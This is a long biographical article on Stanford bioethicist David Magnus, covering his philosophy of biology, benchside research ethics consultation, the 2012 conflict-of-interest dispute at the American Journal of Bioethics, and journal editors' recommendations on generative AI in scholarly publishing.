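# David Magnus: a career in bioethics and the work on machine learning in medicine

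## How did David Magnus move from the philosophy of biology to bioethics?

David Magnus is a philosopher at Stanford University who works on the ethics of medicine and the life sciences. Stanford Medicine's faculty biography, *David Magnus*, lists him as Thomas A. Raffin Professor of Medicine and Biomedical Ethics, professor of pediatrics and of medicine, associate dean of research, and editor-in-chief of the *American Journal of Bioethics* (AJOB). He previously directed the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics for about two decades.

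Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health care and the life sciences. *Bioethics* (2019), ideaXme's introduction to an interview with Magnus, defines the field more broadly to include every question that arises where biology and medicine meet politics, law, theology and philosophy. A bioethicist may spend parts of the same week on a hospital ward, in a committee room, in a laboratory and at a desk.

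The ward work is clinical ethics consultation, which means advising clinicians, patients and families on hard decisions about care. Suppose a patient on a ventilator cannot speak and the patient's children disagree about whether to keep the ventilator on. An ethicist reads the chart, talks to the medical team and the family, works out who has the authority to decide and what the patient would have wanted, and makes a nonbinding recommendation. In The Stanford Daily's *Magnus on ethics in bioengineering research* (2018), Magnus described running such a service, with weekly rounds in the intensive care unit.

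Most studies on people in the United States need the approval of an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether the risks are reasonable given the benefits, whether the researchers have minimized those risks, and whether participants know what they are agreeing to. Magnus is vice-chair of the board for All of Us, the precision medicine program of the National Institutes of Health. He told The Stanford Daily that such rules are often very narrow and miss the larger issues. Research ethics consultation, or benchside consultation, is meant to address some of those issues. Ethicists advise scientists who are planning or running a study, but have no power to approve or forbid it.

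A bioethicist's job also includes scholarship and advising governments. Magnus's scholarship has used surveys, interviews and focus groups as well as philosophical argument. Arthur Caplan, who ran the bioethics center where Magnus worked before Stanford, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the job involved dying babies, people desperate to have babies, and the need to work with industry without getting "completely co-opted".

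### Fish, primroses and what counts as evidence

Magnus majored in philosophy at the University of California, Riverside, and Stanford University's *David Magnus* confirms that he earned a doctorate in the same subject at Stanford. The year of the doctorate is less clear. IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, lists the thesis under 1993, while The Stanford Daily printed "Ph.D. '89" after his name. He is already "Dr. Magnus" in a National Science Foundation grant abstract on the same research, available on the grants database Grantome, and the award number begins with 89, which is how the foundation usually marks the fiscal year. This favors 1989 but is not decisive, because grant abstracts can be imprecise about titles.

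Magnus's thesis, *In Defense of Natural History*, was about David Starr Jordan and the role of isolation in evolution. Natural history here means studying organisms by collecting, describing and mapping them where they live. Jordan was a fish biologist and the first president of Stanford. Arizona State University's *David Starr Jordan (1851–1931)* records that he also advocated eugenic sterilization. Magnus defended Jordan's biology, in particular the claim that new species arise when a barrier divides an existing one.

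In this mechanism, a barrier such as a river, a mountain range or a strip of land splits a population in two. The halves can no longer interbreed, so each accumulates its own differences, and after enough generations they are separate species. As evidence, Jordan observed in 1905 that the nearest relative of a species tends to live in a neighboring area across a barrier, rather than in the same place or far away.

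His opponents were the mutation theorists, who followed the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries. De Vries had bred evening primroses and seen what looked like new species appear in a single generation and breed true. If species could arise in one jump, isolation mattered little to their origin. Anyone with a garden could also repeat de Vries's experiment, unlike the separation of two populations of fish.

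Magnus took up this quarrel in *Heuristics and Biases in Evolutionary Biology* (1996). Nine of the items he cites appeared in the journal *Science* in 1905 and 1906, when the argument was at its height. He argued that the two camps disagreed less about the facts than about what makes science good. The mutation theorists valued replication most, so their long-run goal was to replace field evidence with experimental evidence. The natural historians relied on what the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell had named the consilience of inductions, the principle that a hypothesis earns belief when several independent kinds of fact support it, which gave them reason to seek as many kinds of evidence as possible.

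The "heuristics and biases" of the title come from the philosopher William Wimsatt. A heuristic is a shortcut that takes little effort and usually works, but fails in a predictable direction when it fails. In this case, a biologist who prizes replication will tend to overlook causes that are too slow or too large for an experiment, such as geographic isolation, which is both.

Magnus made a broader claim in the grant abstract, which covers work he did with the philosopher of biology James Griesemer at the University of California, Davis. They traced a mostly West Coast tradition in animal ecology, from Jordan's studies of barriers to Joseph Grinnell's work at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley on how the environment limits where animals live. Magnus thought that historians of American ecology had largely ignored these people, and that philosophers had wrongly treated natural history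 as description without theory. He held that it had a theoretical component, and that its practitioners "often had good evidence for their theoretical views".

Later biology favored Jordan's view over de Vries's. The University of Rochester's *Journal Club, Sept. 11th* describes geographic isolation as widely recognized among the most important factors in the formation of species. Botanists traced most of de Vries's new primroses to the plant's peculiar chromosomes. His results could be repeated but did not generalize to other organisms, which is roughly the failure one would expect from a shortcut that rewards repeatability above all. Magnus's claim, however, depends on how good Jordan's evidence was in 1905, which these later findings cannot establish.

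In a 1996 paper, Magnus also discussed the development of species concepts, the competing definitions biologists use to decide where one species stops and another begins. In a 1998 paper, he criticized a common textbook definition of evolution as a change in allele frequencies (an allele is one version of a gene). He argued that a population can evolve without such a change, according to the abstract reproduced in PhilPeople's *David Magnus*.

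A calculation with invented numbers shows how (Magnus's own example was the pocket mouse). In a population of 100 mice, each with two copies of a gene that comes in two versions, or alleles, A and a, 25 are AA, 50 are Aa and 25 are aa. Of the 200 copies, 100 are A, so the frequency of A is one half. If predators eat 15 of the AA mice and 15 of the aa mice, 10 AA, 50 Aa and 10 aa survive. They carry 140 copies, of which 70 are A, so the frequency of A is still one half. But the genotype frequencies have changed, with Aa mice rising from half the population to more than two-thirds.

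Magnus's target was genic selectionism, the view that alleles can always be seen as the units on which natural selection acts. Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin offered a counterexample in 1982. Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher answered in 1988 with a defense that, according to Magnus, works only if population boundaries are a matter of convention. He thought the pocket mouse was the stronger objection. The invented case above counts against the claim about selection, because the predators favored one type of mouse over the others and allele frequencies don't reflect this. A defender of the definition can still reply that one round of random mating among the survivors would restore the original proportions, and that a change that vanishes in a generation barely counts as evolution.

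### Pennsylvania and the turn to genes

Magnus had begun moving toward ethics by the time these papers came out, and his two careers overlapped for several years. He signed the 1996 paper on heuristics from a post in "Ethics and Science" at the University of Puget Sound in Tacoma, Washington. IsisCB also connects him with a 1994 collection on the history and philosophy of modern genetics, *Genes and Human Self-Knowledge*. The pocket mouse paper appeared after he had joined a bioethics center.

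Magnus worked under Caplan at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Bioethics, where he was director of graduate studies from 1997 to 2003. Those dates come from the *Chronicle* profile, which Bioethics Today's *San Francisco Chronicle Puts the Focus on David Magnus* quotes at length. The post is a tribute from colleagues at AJOB, the journal Magnus helped found in 1999, so its praise may be biased. Caplan is more specific in the profile, saying that Magnus could take in complex information and "boil it down in a way that nonspecialists can understand".

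Much of what Magnus wrote in and just after these years was about genes, and "The Concept of Genetic Disease" (2004) is the piece closest to his training. It addresses an old problem about causes. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, damages the brain when a child has two faulty copies of a certain gene and eats an ordinary diet, which contains the amino acid phenylalanine. Physicians call the disease genetic, although both conditions are necessary and a strict diet from birth prevents most of the harm. In a population where everybody eats normally, the gene determines who gets sick. If everybody had two faulty copies, diet would determine who gets sick, and the same disease would look environmental.

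According to a later book chapter, *Defining genetic disease*, Magnus considered when a gene should be treated as the main cause of a disease. He distinguished three competing concepts of genetic disease, each tied to a different approach to causation, and found none of them really acceptable. He instead based his definition on how medicine uses the term. This pragmatic definition works only if that use is reasonably coherent. A skeptic can reply that it isn't and that the term has no clear clinical purpose, since genetic counselors get more help from the notion of an *inherited* disease and the label "genetic" does not reliably identify the conditions that gene therapy could treat.

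Magnus's 2004 argument about genetic disease resembles his earlier one about the pocket mouse. In 1998 he denied that alleles can always be seen as the units of selection, and in 2004 he rejected three ways of explaining what makes a disease genetic. Both times he examined a gene-centered way of speaking and found that it explained less than it was supposed to. The abstracts of his 1996 and 1998 papers discuss only biology, and Magnus himself would have to confirm whether defending naturalists taught him how to weigh evidence in a hospital.

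Magnus turned next to property with *Who Owns Life?* (2002), which he edited with Caplan and Glenn McGee. Companies and universities were then patenting human genes in large numbers. The United States Supreme Court had opened the way in 1980 by allowing a patent on a living bacterium. Magnus wrote the introduction and a chapter on agricultural biotechnology with the subtitle "Bioprospecting or Biopiracy?". In bioprospecting, a company searches a region's plants, and often its people's knowledge of those plants, for something it can sell. Supporters use that term, but critics call it piracy when the company takes out a patent and the people who knew the plant's uses get nothing.

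A later chapter, "Risk Management versus the Precautionary Principle" (2008), concerns the dispute over genetically engineered organisms, and its subtitle calls agnotology a strategy in that dispute. Agnotology is the study of how ignorance comes about and whom it serves. Under risk management, regulators act on hazards that somebody has demonstrated, so a missing study favors the new crop. The same gap counts against the crop under the precautionary principle, which can justify restrictions when a serious harm is possible but not yet proven. Ignorance can serve as a strategy because one side of the dispute has something to gain from it under either policy.

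Magnus also worked directly with scientists. In 1999, while at Pennsylvania, he and colleagues published "Ethical Considerations in Synthesizing a Minimal Genome" in *Science*, alongside research by Craig Venter and the Institute for Genomic Research into the smallest set of genes that can sustain a cell. Ethicists and scholars of religion had studied the project with the scientists before it succeeded. Some years later, Eckard Wimmer's group alarmed the press by making a virus from synthetic DNA. Magnus told The Stanford Daily that the ethicists could then point to an article that had already set out the issues and how to regulate them.

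He called this "prophylactic ethics". He argued that scientists move forward one step at a time, and that from inside the laboratory each step looks like the logical next one. The public notices only when the work crosses some line, and then "everybody goes nuts". Ethicists who join early can foresee which step will do that. The story comes from a participant who told it almost two decades later, and it doesn't show that the article changed the reporting or the research. Caplan's worry about co-optation also applies to laboratories as well as companies, because an ethicist who has spent years inside a project may find it harder to tell the scientists to stop. Magnus's own remedy was to bring in members of the public as well, early enough for them to have a say.

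His advice to government in this period was mostly about engineered crops and animals. ReligionLink, a directory of experts for journalists, lists him on a National Research Council committee on bioconfinement, the use of biological methods such as induced sterility to keep engineered organisms from spreading or passing their genes to wild relatives. It also lists his consulting for the World Bank on food security and his seat on the Secretary of Agriculture's advisory committee on biotechnology. By the time that entry appeared, Magnus had moved to Stanford, where his work would deal far more with patients and hospitals.

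## What did Magnus do as director of the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics?

Magnus moved from Pennsylvania to Stanford in the summer of 2003 as an associate professor of pediatrics. The Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics (the Center) was then fourteen years old. Its founders were Thomas Raffin, a lung and intensive care physician, and Ernlé Young, a professor of biomedical ethics who also chaired the hospital's ethics committee.

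Magnus shared the job at first. The Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics' *SCBE In The News* (2004), a digest of press coverage, lists him as co-director in its February and July 2004 issues. Bioethics Today's *Benchside Ethics Superheroes at Stanford* quotes a *Nature* article, probably one by Helen Pilcher from 2006, that calls him director. The co-directorship therefore seems to have ended between July 2004 and 2006. Barbara Koenig, executive director for a decade, left for the Mayo Clinic in 2005, according to the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics' *Emeritus Faculty and Staff*, and her departure may have prompted the change.

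The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics expands initiatives for ethics in genetics research* (2025) dates his directorship from 2003 to 2024, including the shared period. His successor was Holly Tabor, who studies the ethics of genetics and of care for people with disabilities. She had been associate director for clinical ethics and education, and became a full professor on February 1, 2024, according to Stanford University's *Report of the president* (2024). A copy of the Center's leadership page from April 2024 already lists her as director, so if the newspaper's dates are right, she took over in the first four months of that year. Stanford's course catalog still includes an old biography that describes Magnus as director.

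Stanford University's *Endowed Positions at Stanford* lists Magnus as the current holder of the Thomas A. Raffin Professorship in Medicine and Biomedical Ethics, a chair named for the Center's co-founder. The 2004 digest lists him only as an associate professor, but he had the title by January 2012, when Susan Ipaktchian (2012), a writer for the medical school, interviewed him, so he was appointed between those dates.

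### Money, people and the Center's growth

By Magnus's account, the Center had little grant money when he joined and was "not a major player in bioethics". He told The Stanford Daily that it was later among the first federally funded centers of excellence in research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics (ELSI). It also won a T32, a federal grant for training researchers.

ITHS's *CRECC Member Biosketches* (2018), a directory of research ethicists, lists Stanford's Center for Integration of Research on Genetics and Ethics as an ELSI center of excellence supported by the National Institutes of Health. Stanford Medicine's *Ethical gray zones in biomedical research* reports that the National Human Genome Research Institute later awarded $7.1 million to make Stanford the national coordinating hub for ELSI information. By January 2025, a further $9.4 million had been awarded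 for a five-year expansion with Columbia University and other partners.

However, Mildred Cho, the Center's associate director, was in charge of these projects. She directed the center of excellence and led the coordinating hub with Sandra Soo-Jin Lee of Columbia. The grants that best document the Center's growth were largely Cho's work, though Magnus deserves some credit as director. Henry Greely, a law professor who writes on cloning, genetics and stem cells, chaired the steering committee and was part of the team that advised scientists.

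Magnus's own contribution is harder to measure. A *San Francisco Chronicle* profile, partly reproduced by Bioethics Today, portrays him as a "dynamo" who lectured to a genetics class for two hours after flying in from Ottawa. Cho told the newspaper that he was a workaholic who would "run himself to exhaustion in an attempt to help his colleagues". Caplan added that bioethicists with a public profile draw criticism from colleagues, some of whom resent the attention. Wikipedia dates the profile to 2016, but it is almost certainly several years older, because it describes Caplan as the current director of Pennsylvania's bioethics center, a post he left in 2012.

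Magnus also taught an ethics course with the bioengineer Russ Altman. When Stanford planned its bioengineering major, faculty elsewhere on campus objected to training people in such powerful technology without teaching them ethics, and Magnus helped Altman get a grant for the course. In 2018 Magnus told The Stanford Daily that about 180 students had signed up that quarter. He admitted that a companion plan to include ethics lessons throughout the bioengineering curriculum had made less progress than he and Altman had hoped.

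The Center has since gained new sources of money. In 2026 Stanford renamed it the Laurie J. Girand Center for Biomedical Ethics after a gift from Girand and her husband, Scott McGregor, a retired technology executive. Stanford University's *Transformative gift advances biomedical ethics* (2026) describes a new fund for early, risky research projects. Magnus welcomed the fund because public money is too scarce and, in his view, cannot support a response to ethical problems "in real time". The Center also advises companies, and its faculty have worked with the drug maker GSK on its approach to AI in drug discovery. Caplan had this kind of work in mind when he warned of being co-opted. The couple's gift could reduce that danger by making the Center less dependent on industry, although the university also wants the gift to pay for new industry collaborations.

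### Ethics advice at the laboratory bench

In 2005 the Center launched the Benchside Ethics Consultation Service, the program most closely tied to Magnus's ideas. Its name plays on the bedside consultations that ethicists hold in hospitals. Magnus and Cho founded the service, and PhilPeople lists an earlier conference paper in which they proposed the idea with Greely and the historian of biology Jane Maienschein. Magnus and Cho had done something similar in the 1990s in the minimal genome project, which resulted in a 1999 article in *Science* with Cho as first author and Magnus as second.

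According to the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics' *BECS FAQ*, anyone at the university could request a free consultation, including junior members of a research team, people taking part in a study and the review board. Under the Center's *Benchside Ethics Consultation Service (BECS) Consultation Procedure*, the team member who took the call either answered on the spot, which doctors call a curbside consultation, or brought in the core team of Cho, Magnus, Greely and Sally Tobin. If the four lacked the necessary expertise, they found someone who had it. Within 48 hours of the consultation, the researcher received a written report with the background, the ethical and social issues and, where appropriate, specific recommendations.

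The researcher could then ignore the report. The Laurie J. Girand Center for Biomedical Ethics forbids researchers from presenting a consultation as the center's approval.

Magnus gave Ipaktchian an example of what a consultant adds. A geneticist testing a volunteer's DNA for a study might discover an unrelated medical condition, and a review board may take no position on whether to tell the volunteer. A consultant can recommend which results to return and what the consent form should promise, ideally before anyone gives a sample. Almost half of the service's first consultations involved such incidental findings.

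Review boards also don't cover some research, such as experiments on animals or work whose main risk is to society. In a 2012 commentary in *Science Translational Medicine*, Magnus, Cho and Molly Havard listed eleven situations in which scientists should consider asking for advice. These include first-in-human trials in children, research on indigenous peoples, and dual-use research, which could help someone build a weapon as well as cure a disease. Scientific American's *Does Your Average Scientist Need an Ethicist on Call?* reports that review boards mainly check compliance with the law and do not always have a member trained in bioethics.

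Cho, Tobin and colleagues (2008) reported in *Research Ethics Consultation* that consultations in the service's pilot had led to changes in study designs, consent forms, grant applications and even institutional policies, and that researchers valued concrete recommendations most. The people who ran the service did these preliminary evaluations themselves, without a comparison group. The evaluations show that some scientists took the advice, but not that it made their studies more ethical.

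McCormick, Boyce and Cho (2009), in *Biomedical Scientists' Perceptions of Ethical and Social Implications*, measured demand more broadly. They interviewed 16 Stanford researchers, held focus groups with 29, and mailed a survey to scientists at seven American universities, and 856 replied. About half thought a consultation service would be at least moderately useful to researchers at their institution. Fewer expected it to be that useful to them personally, and only 14 percent expected it to be very or extremely useful to them. Among those who studied people, 51 percent expected at least moderate personal benefit, compared with 32 percent of the rest.

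McCormick and colleagues concluded that a substantial share of researchers would use such a service if they knew about it. That seems generous, since the average rating of personal usefulness was 2.33 on a scale from one to five, not far above "slightly". Only 8 percent had ever discussed the implications of their work with a bioethicist.

Use of the consultation service grew slowly. Magnus told Ipaktchian that it had begun with perhaps one consultation every other month and had reached about two a month by 2012. He hoped for one a week by the end of that year. Stanford's service was busy by national standards. *Current landscape of research ethics consultation services*, based on a 2021 survey, found that the share of services with fifteen or fewer consultations a year had not changed since 2010. But while more than half of services had handled no cases in the year before the 2010 survey,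 only four reported none in 2021.

The service depends on researchers to notice a problem and ask about it, a weakness that better publicity would not fix. Of the researchers McCormick and colleagues surveyed, 41 percent said their work had never raised an ethical or societal question. Some were surely right, but others may have been the people who most needed advice. Asking for a consultation could also get junior scientists into trouble with their boss, as one postdoctoral fellow explained in an interview.

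Confidentiality creates another difficulty. The consultants promised it to the scientists they advised, but Magnus and Cho told *Nature* that they would still have to report any misconduct they found. For lesser faults Magnus preferred persuasion, saying he did not think bioethicists "should be policing research". This makes it easier for scientists to speak openly, but a consultant may know about a questionable study and have no way to stop it. *Nature* noted that the service was not meant to police research but had to avoid looking as if it existed only for show. At the time, federal funding protected the Stanford team by making it financially independent of the scientists it advised.

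"Strangers at the Benchside" (Cho, Magnus, Greely and co-authors, 2008) compared several models of consultation and described Stanford's team approach, but left basic matters open. AJOB printed the article with replies from other scholars. The abstract attached to *Response to Open Peer Commentaries* (Cho, Tobin and colleagues, 2008) lists the scope, composition and purpose of consultation services among the unresolved questions. *Points to Consider* (Beskow, Grady and colleagues, 2009) raised the possibility of conflicts of interest between consultants and review boards. For instance, an ethicist who helps design a study and then sits on the board that reviews it would be judging their own advice.

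Even a good consultation includes only experts. In the 2018 interview on "prophylactic ethics", Magnus described two ways to involve other people. In deliberative democracy, organizers choose a sample of the public, sometimes with extra places for groups they consider vulnerable. The participants learn about the subject, discuss it, and give advice or even set the policy. In deliberative stakeholder engagement, patients, scientists and others with a direct interest meet to work out a policy they can all accept.

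Magnus thought public engagement was especially important in fields such as synthetic biology, where the public bears the risk of misuse. Many scientists found the idea strange. Some told him that getting geneticists and data specialists to agree had been hard enough, and that they could not imagine adding patients. Magnus said that engagement makes it possible to claim "public buy-in", but a critic could fairly ask whether participants are free to say no.

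### Consent when ordinary care becomes research

Magnus and several Stanford colleagues also studied patient consent in learning health systems, a problem that neither consultants nor review boards had solved. A learning health system is a hospital or network that uses its routine care to find out which treatments work best. For example, if doctors at one hospital choose between two standard blood pressure drugs mostly out of habit, the hospital could assign patients to one drug or the other at random and compare the results. Every patient would receive an accepted treatment, but chance would replace the doctor's choice. The problem was whether the hospital should ask each patient for written consent, as it would for an experimental drug.

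"Adrift in the Gray Zone" (2016), by Lee, Magnus, Cho and others, reports on six focus groups in which members of review boards discussed such questions. The members struggled to separate research from efforts to improve care and disagreed about when a board needed to review a project. They were also unsure how much risk randomization adds when a patient might have received either treatment anyway. They wanted patients to know what was happening, but worried that heavy oversight would discourage useful studies and disturb the doctor-patient relationship.

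Six focus groups can show the range of opinion among board members, but not how common each opinion is. Later work suggests that others shared their confusion. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials*, a scoping review of studies on trials run within ordinary care, describes the same uncertainty about risk and about where research begins. Leaders of health systems complained that existing review often delayed or discouraged low-risk studies. American patients were uncomfortable with being included without their knowledge even when the risks were low, which is a problem for the argument that consent can be dropped when the treatments are standard.

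### The hospital and the definition of death

For part of his time as director, Magnus co-chaired Stanford Hospital's ethics committee, which advises on organ donation and on who should make decisions for dying patients who cannot make their own. Tabor is now a co-chair, and Stanford's ethics in society program lists Magnus as a member. He also joined a hospital committee on innovative care, and by 2012 the benchside service was receiving more cases because of Stanford's new policy on innovative treatment. As president of the Association of Bioethics Program Directors, which represented about 60 academic programs, he led a public effort to correct myths about the ethics of proposed health care reforms.

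As a member of the review board for All of Us, Magnus has some of the formal authority that benchside consultants lack. He had a more limited role in the debate over the legal definition of death. Stanford Medicine's faculty biography lists him as an invited observer to the two Uniform Law Commission committees that considered revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under this model law, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain" have irreversibly stopped. Some patients who meet the usual medical tests for brain death still release hormones under the brain's control, so the tests do not quite match the law's wording. Legislators could require stricter tests or loosen the wording, and either choice would affect which patients can become organ donors.

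## What has Magnus done as editor of the American Journal of Bioethics?

Magnus became editor-in-chief of AJOB in early 2012, while he was still running the Center, and shared the post until the end of that year. The job lets him influence what other bioethicists argue about, largely because of the journal's format.

Each issue contains target articles, which are full papers on a pressing problem, and open peer commentaries, in which other scholars reply. A target article on dropping written consent in low-risk trials might appear with replies from a lawyer, a nurse and a statistician. According to The American Journal of Bioethics' *Open Peer Commentary calls*, the editors ask for proposals about once a month. Scholars send in two to four sentences, and the editors give those they choose two to three weeks to write up to 1,500 words.

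Target articles go through double-blind review. The editorial team reviews commentaries itself and may reject one without giving a reason, even after approving it. The editors therefore choose both the question and who answers it in print. The journal's *About this journal* gives an acceptance rate of 37 percent, but this may overstate a target article's chances, because the submission system also treats commentary proposals as manuscripts.

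### Who founded the journal

Glenn McGee, who worked at Pennsylvania's bioethics center at the same time as Magnus, was AJOB's founding editor-in-chief and ran the journal for its first eleven years. Scientific American's *An Unethical Ethicist?* (2008) reports that McGee and Magnus co-founded the journal, while *Editor's Move Sparks Backlash* (Cyranoski, 2012) credits McGee alone. "Co-founder" is a fair description of Magnus, but there is little evidence for it.

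The American Journal of Bioethics' launch date also varies by source. It is 1999 on the journal's *About* page, 2000 in a 2012 press release, and 2001 in Scientific American. These dates probably mark different stages of the same launch, since PhilPeople dates a piece by Magnus in the third issue of the first volume to 2001.

### The change of editors in 2012

In June 2011, before McGee left, Hilde Lindemann, a former president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, resigned from AJOB's board because she saw no oversight of the journal. She wrote that board members could hardly find out its acceptance rate, its finances or even who owned it. Magnus later told the Center for Health Journalism, for *Second Editor Leaves Ethics Journal in Less Than a Year* (2012), that AJOB had published an article accusing Lindemann and some colleagues of acting unethically, and that nobody else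 had resigned after her. Lindemann has said that the article contained errors and that its lead author had undisclosed conflicts of interest. Magnus's answer suggests a motive for her resignation but does not address her complaint about oversight.

In December 2011 McGee became president for ethics and strategic initiatives at Celltex Therapeutics, a Houston company that marketed stem cell products for uses the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved. The journal did not immediately announce the move.

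Magnus and Johnson McGee explained the succession in a joint letter. McGee recommended Magnus, then a co-editor, to the publisher, Taylor & Francis. Magnus accepted on the condition that Summer Johnson McGee, the journal's executive editor since 2008 and McGee's wife, become editor-in-chief with him. In January 2012, the parties agreed to a handover on March 1, then moved it up to February 13. On February 10, Shanks (2012) reported in *Unethical Bioethicists?* that the bioethicist Leigh Turner was calling on the entire editorial board to resign.

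One member who did was John Lantos, a pediatrician and another former president of the society. He asked colleagues to imagine the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* becoming a vice president at the drug company Merck while remaining editor. McGee left Celltex on February 28, after less than three months.

### The charges and Magnus's replies

In *David Magnus Corrects the Record Regarding AJOB*, Magnus answered the critics point by point. His strongest reply concerned the journal's offices. Elliott (2012) had written in *The Celltex Affair*, an article for Slate, that AJOB moved into the offices of a stem cell clinic. Magnus replied that the journal had its own address in Houston and that Celltex had never housed it. The journal had printed the same address in its press release about the new editors.

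In *Slate retracts story on Glenn McGee and Celltex following lawsuit threats* (2012), Elliott conceded the mistake to Retraction Watch but called it minor. Slate withdrew the whole article, citing its own editorial shortcomings, while Elliott blamed fear of a lawsuit. Magnus's reply also left out a change of address that Shanks noticed in the journal's weekly email. The address changed from Kansas City to Houston in December, the month the journal's editor, McGee, joined the Houston company, though the new address was not in the company's building.

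The more serious charge was that McGee had worked for Celltex and AJOB at the same time. Critics told Cyranoski that McGee's duty to the journal conflicted with the company's interest in promoting unapproved treatments. Magnus answered that McGee had decided to resign when he first expected to move to the private sector, and that several leaders in the field knew this. He also said McGee had no role in overseeing or accepting manuscripts during the transition. According to the joint letter, McGee's role became purely advisory in November.

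This reply narrows the charge but does not refute it. McGee kept the title for about two months after joining Celltex, and even the news digest of Magnus's own Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics said McGee had joined the company "while remaining editor". The journal's manuscript records could show whether he influenced any article in that time, but the public has only the word of Magnus and his colleagues.

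The lack of openness is harder to defend. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Rick Perry, Glenn McGee and Selling Texas Stem Cells*, Turner documented that somebody had removed the first online notice of McGee's pending resignation and posted another that made it seem he had left AJOB before he started at Celltex. Magnus's point-by-point reply does not mention this.

Critics also called Johnson McGee's appointment nepotism. Magnus said that the appointment was his idea, not her husband's, that the publisher made the final decision, and that she was a scholar in her own right who had been doing much of the work without recognition. The press release, issued before the handover, describes her appointment as Magnus's condition, so he did not invent this account after the criticism began. But the joint letter shows that McGee had recommended Magnus, so McGee had some influence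 on his wife's appointment even if he never mentioned her name.

The last charge was that she had a conflict of interest too large to manage. Philosophical Comment's *John Lantos resigns from the AJOB editorial board* (2012), a post by a bioethicist who admired the journal, argued that spouses normally share their finances, so her husband's stake in Celltex was also hers. Magnus replied that every journal has such conflicts and that hers was unusual only because people knew about it. He said she would step aside from any paper touching on her husband's business, which he expected to be a minority of submissions, and he would review every manuscript himself. According to BioEdge's *American bioethics shaken by dispute over conflict of interest*, he told Inside Higher Ed that half of his Stanford faculty had spouses in biotechnology or in law firms that might represent the industry.

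Stepping aside is the standard remedy, and it works well for a single manuscript but less well for an editor who also helps decide which subjects deserve a target article and who gets to comment. The arrangement was hardly tested, because McGee left Celltex fifteen days after his wife took over.

In August 2012, AJOB printed a long correction to its November 2010 issue on pain medicine. The Center for Health Journalism counted at least 24 conflicts of interest that the journal had not published, involving at least eight of the issue's 23 authors. A Senate committee was then investigating ties between drug companies and groups that promoted painkillers, including the Kansas City center that had housed the journal. The issue appeared before Magnus was editor-in-chief, but Johnson McGee was running the editorial office at the time, which weakens his case for her as the "backbone of the journal".

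She announced her departure in September. In her farewell note, she wrote that the work no longer felt important to her, and that she could not tell whether she, the field or the journal had changed. Her last working day was September 14, but Magnus explained that she would keep the title until the end of the year because the year's remaining issues had already been edited.

### AJOB after the dispute

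During the dispute, Magnus had promised to replace the ad hoc committee on conflicts of interest with a standing one, and to hold a yearly meeting to tell board members how the journal was doing. The journal's *About* page lists the standing committee's five members, who come from AJOB and its two sister journals, which cover neuroscience and empirical research. One is Mildred Cho, Magnus's longtime colleague at the Center, so the committee is not fully independent of him.

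Lantos eventually returned as an associate editor. Klugman introduced him in *AJOB Announces Two New Editors*, an undated post that mentions a book from 2015. Lantos's return suggests that one of the journal's harshest critics had regained confidence in it under Magnus, though it does not settle who was right in 2012.

The journal kept its format of target articles and commentaries after the change of editors. In *AJOB 2.0*, a 2014 editorial, Magnus, Parsi and Sharp argued that traditional bioethics journals were good at publishing articles but rarely started an immediate conversation, which this format was meant to do. Magnus has written many short editorials, on subjects such as compassionate use (giving patients drugs that regulators have not yet approved) and research within standard care. He wrote one in 2017 with Danton Char, his co-author on the 2018 machine-learning article in another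 journal.

AJOB's impact factor, roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year, has risen steeply. It was 3.986 in 2010, already the highest in its field according to BioEdge, and reached 17.0 in 2023 and 20.8 in 2024. The commentaries printed beside AJOB's articles generally don't inflate the figure, even though each cites the article it answers, because the impact factor for a given year counts citations to articles from the previous two years. Philosophical Comment also noted in 2012 that AJOB cited itself less than most ethics journals did. The rise shows that scholars use the journal more, but not how much of this is due to Magnus.

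### The editors' statement on generative AI

In October 2023 Magnus and eight other editors of bioethics and humanities journals published joint recommendations on generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request. *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, 2023) had six further signatories and appeared in several journals, including AJOB, which ran it as an editorial in March 2024.

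The first recommendation is that no journal should list an AI tool as an author. An author must be accountable for a paper, and although software may be able to explain how it produced a text, the editors held that only persons can be morally responsible for one. They admitted that this could seem to settle the question by definition, but answered that their journals exist partly to maintain a community of people who think responsibly about ethics, not only to produce publishable papers. The rule therefore does not depend on how well AI writes. A critic could reply that a journal could credit the software for its contribution while holding the human authors responsible for the whole paper.

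Kaebnick and colleagues asked authors to describe how they had used AI, to identify the content it generated, and to disclose when in doubt. They wanted readers to be on guard against false citations, which were common in 2023, and to be able to see where a bias in the argument might have come from. They also worried about authors who train a model to imitate a living scholar. The editors thought *Science*'s ban on all AI-generated text was too broad and perhaps impossible to enforce.

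The other recommendations put people in charge of the editorial process. Editors and reviewers may use AI, but should not rely on it alone to judge a paper. Editors remain responsible for choosing reviewers, and human authors and editors are still responsible for the final text. Magnus had made a similar commitment in 2012, when he promised to look at every submission himself.

Three members of the group, but not Magnus, have since changed their minds about disclosure. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025), they and their coauthors argue that authors should be free to decide whether to mention AI that only improved the grammar, style or readability of their own text. They argue that nobody can reliably detect such help or separate it from the author's work, and that admitting to it may prejudice reviewers against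 people who write in a second language. They thus extend to mandatory disclosure the 2023 group's objection that the ban in *Science* was hard to enforce. They still distinguish such editing from having AI write new passages.

AJOB does not appear to have announced a similar change. Its *Information for Authors* has no AI rule of its own and refers authors to more detailed instructions. Many journals in the field leave AI policy to their publishers. Bobier, Rodger and Hurst (2025), in *Artificial intelligence policies in bioethics and health humanities*, found that only 8 of 50 journals had a clear policy of their own, while 54 percent had a publisher with one.

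Other AJOB editors have written about newer forms of AI. Richard Sharp, one of Magnus's associate editors, co-wrote an August 2026 editorial in the journal, *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents* (Stroud and Sharp, 2026), about software that takes over tasks such as scheduling, clinical notes and patient triage.

### Who edits AJOB now

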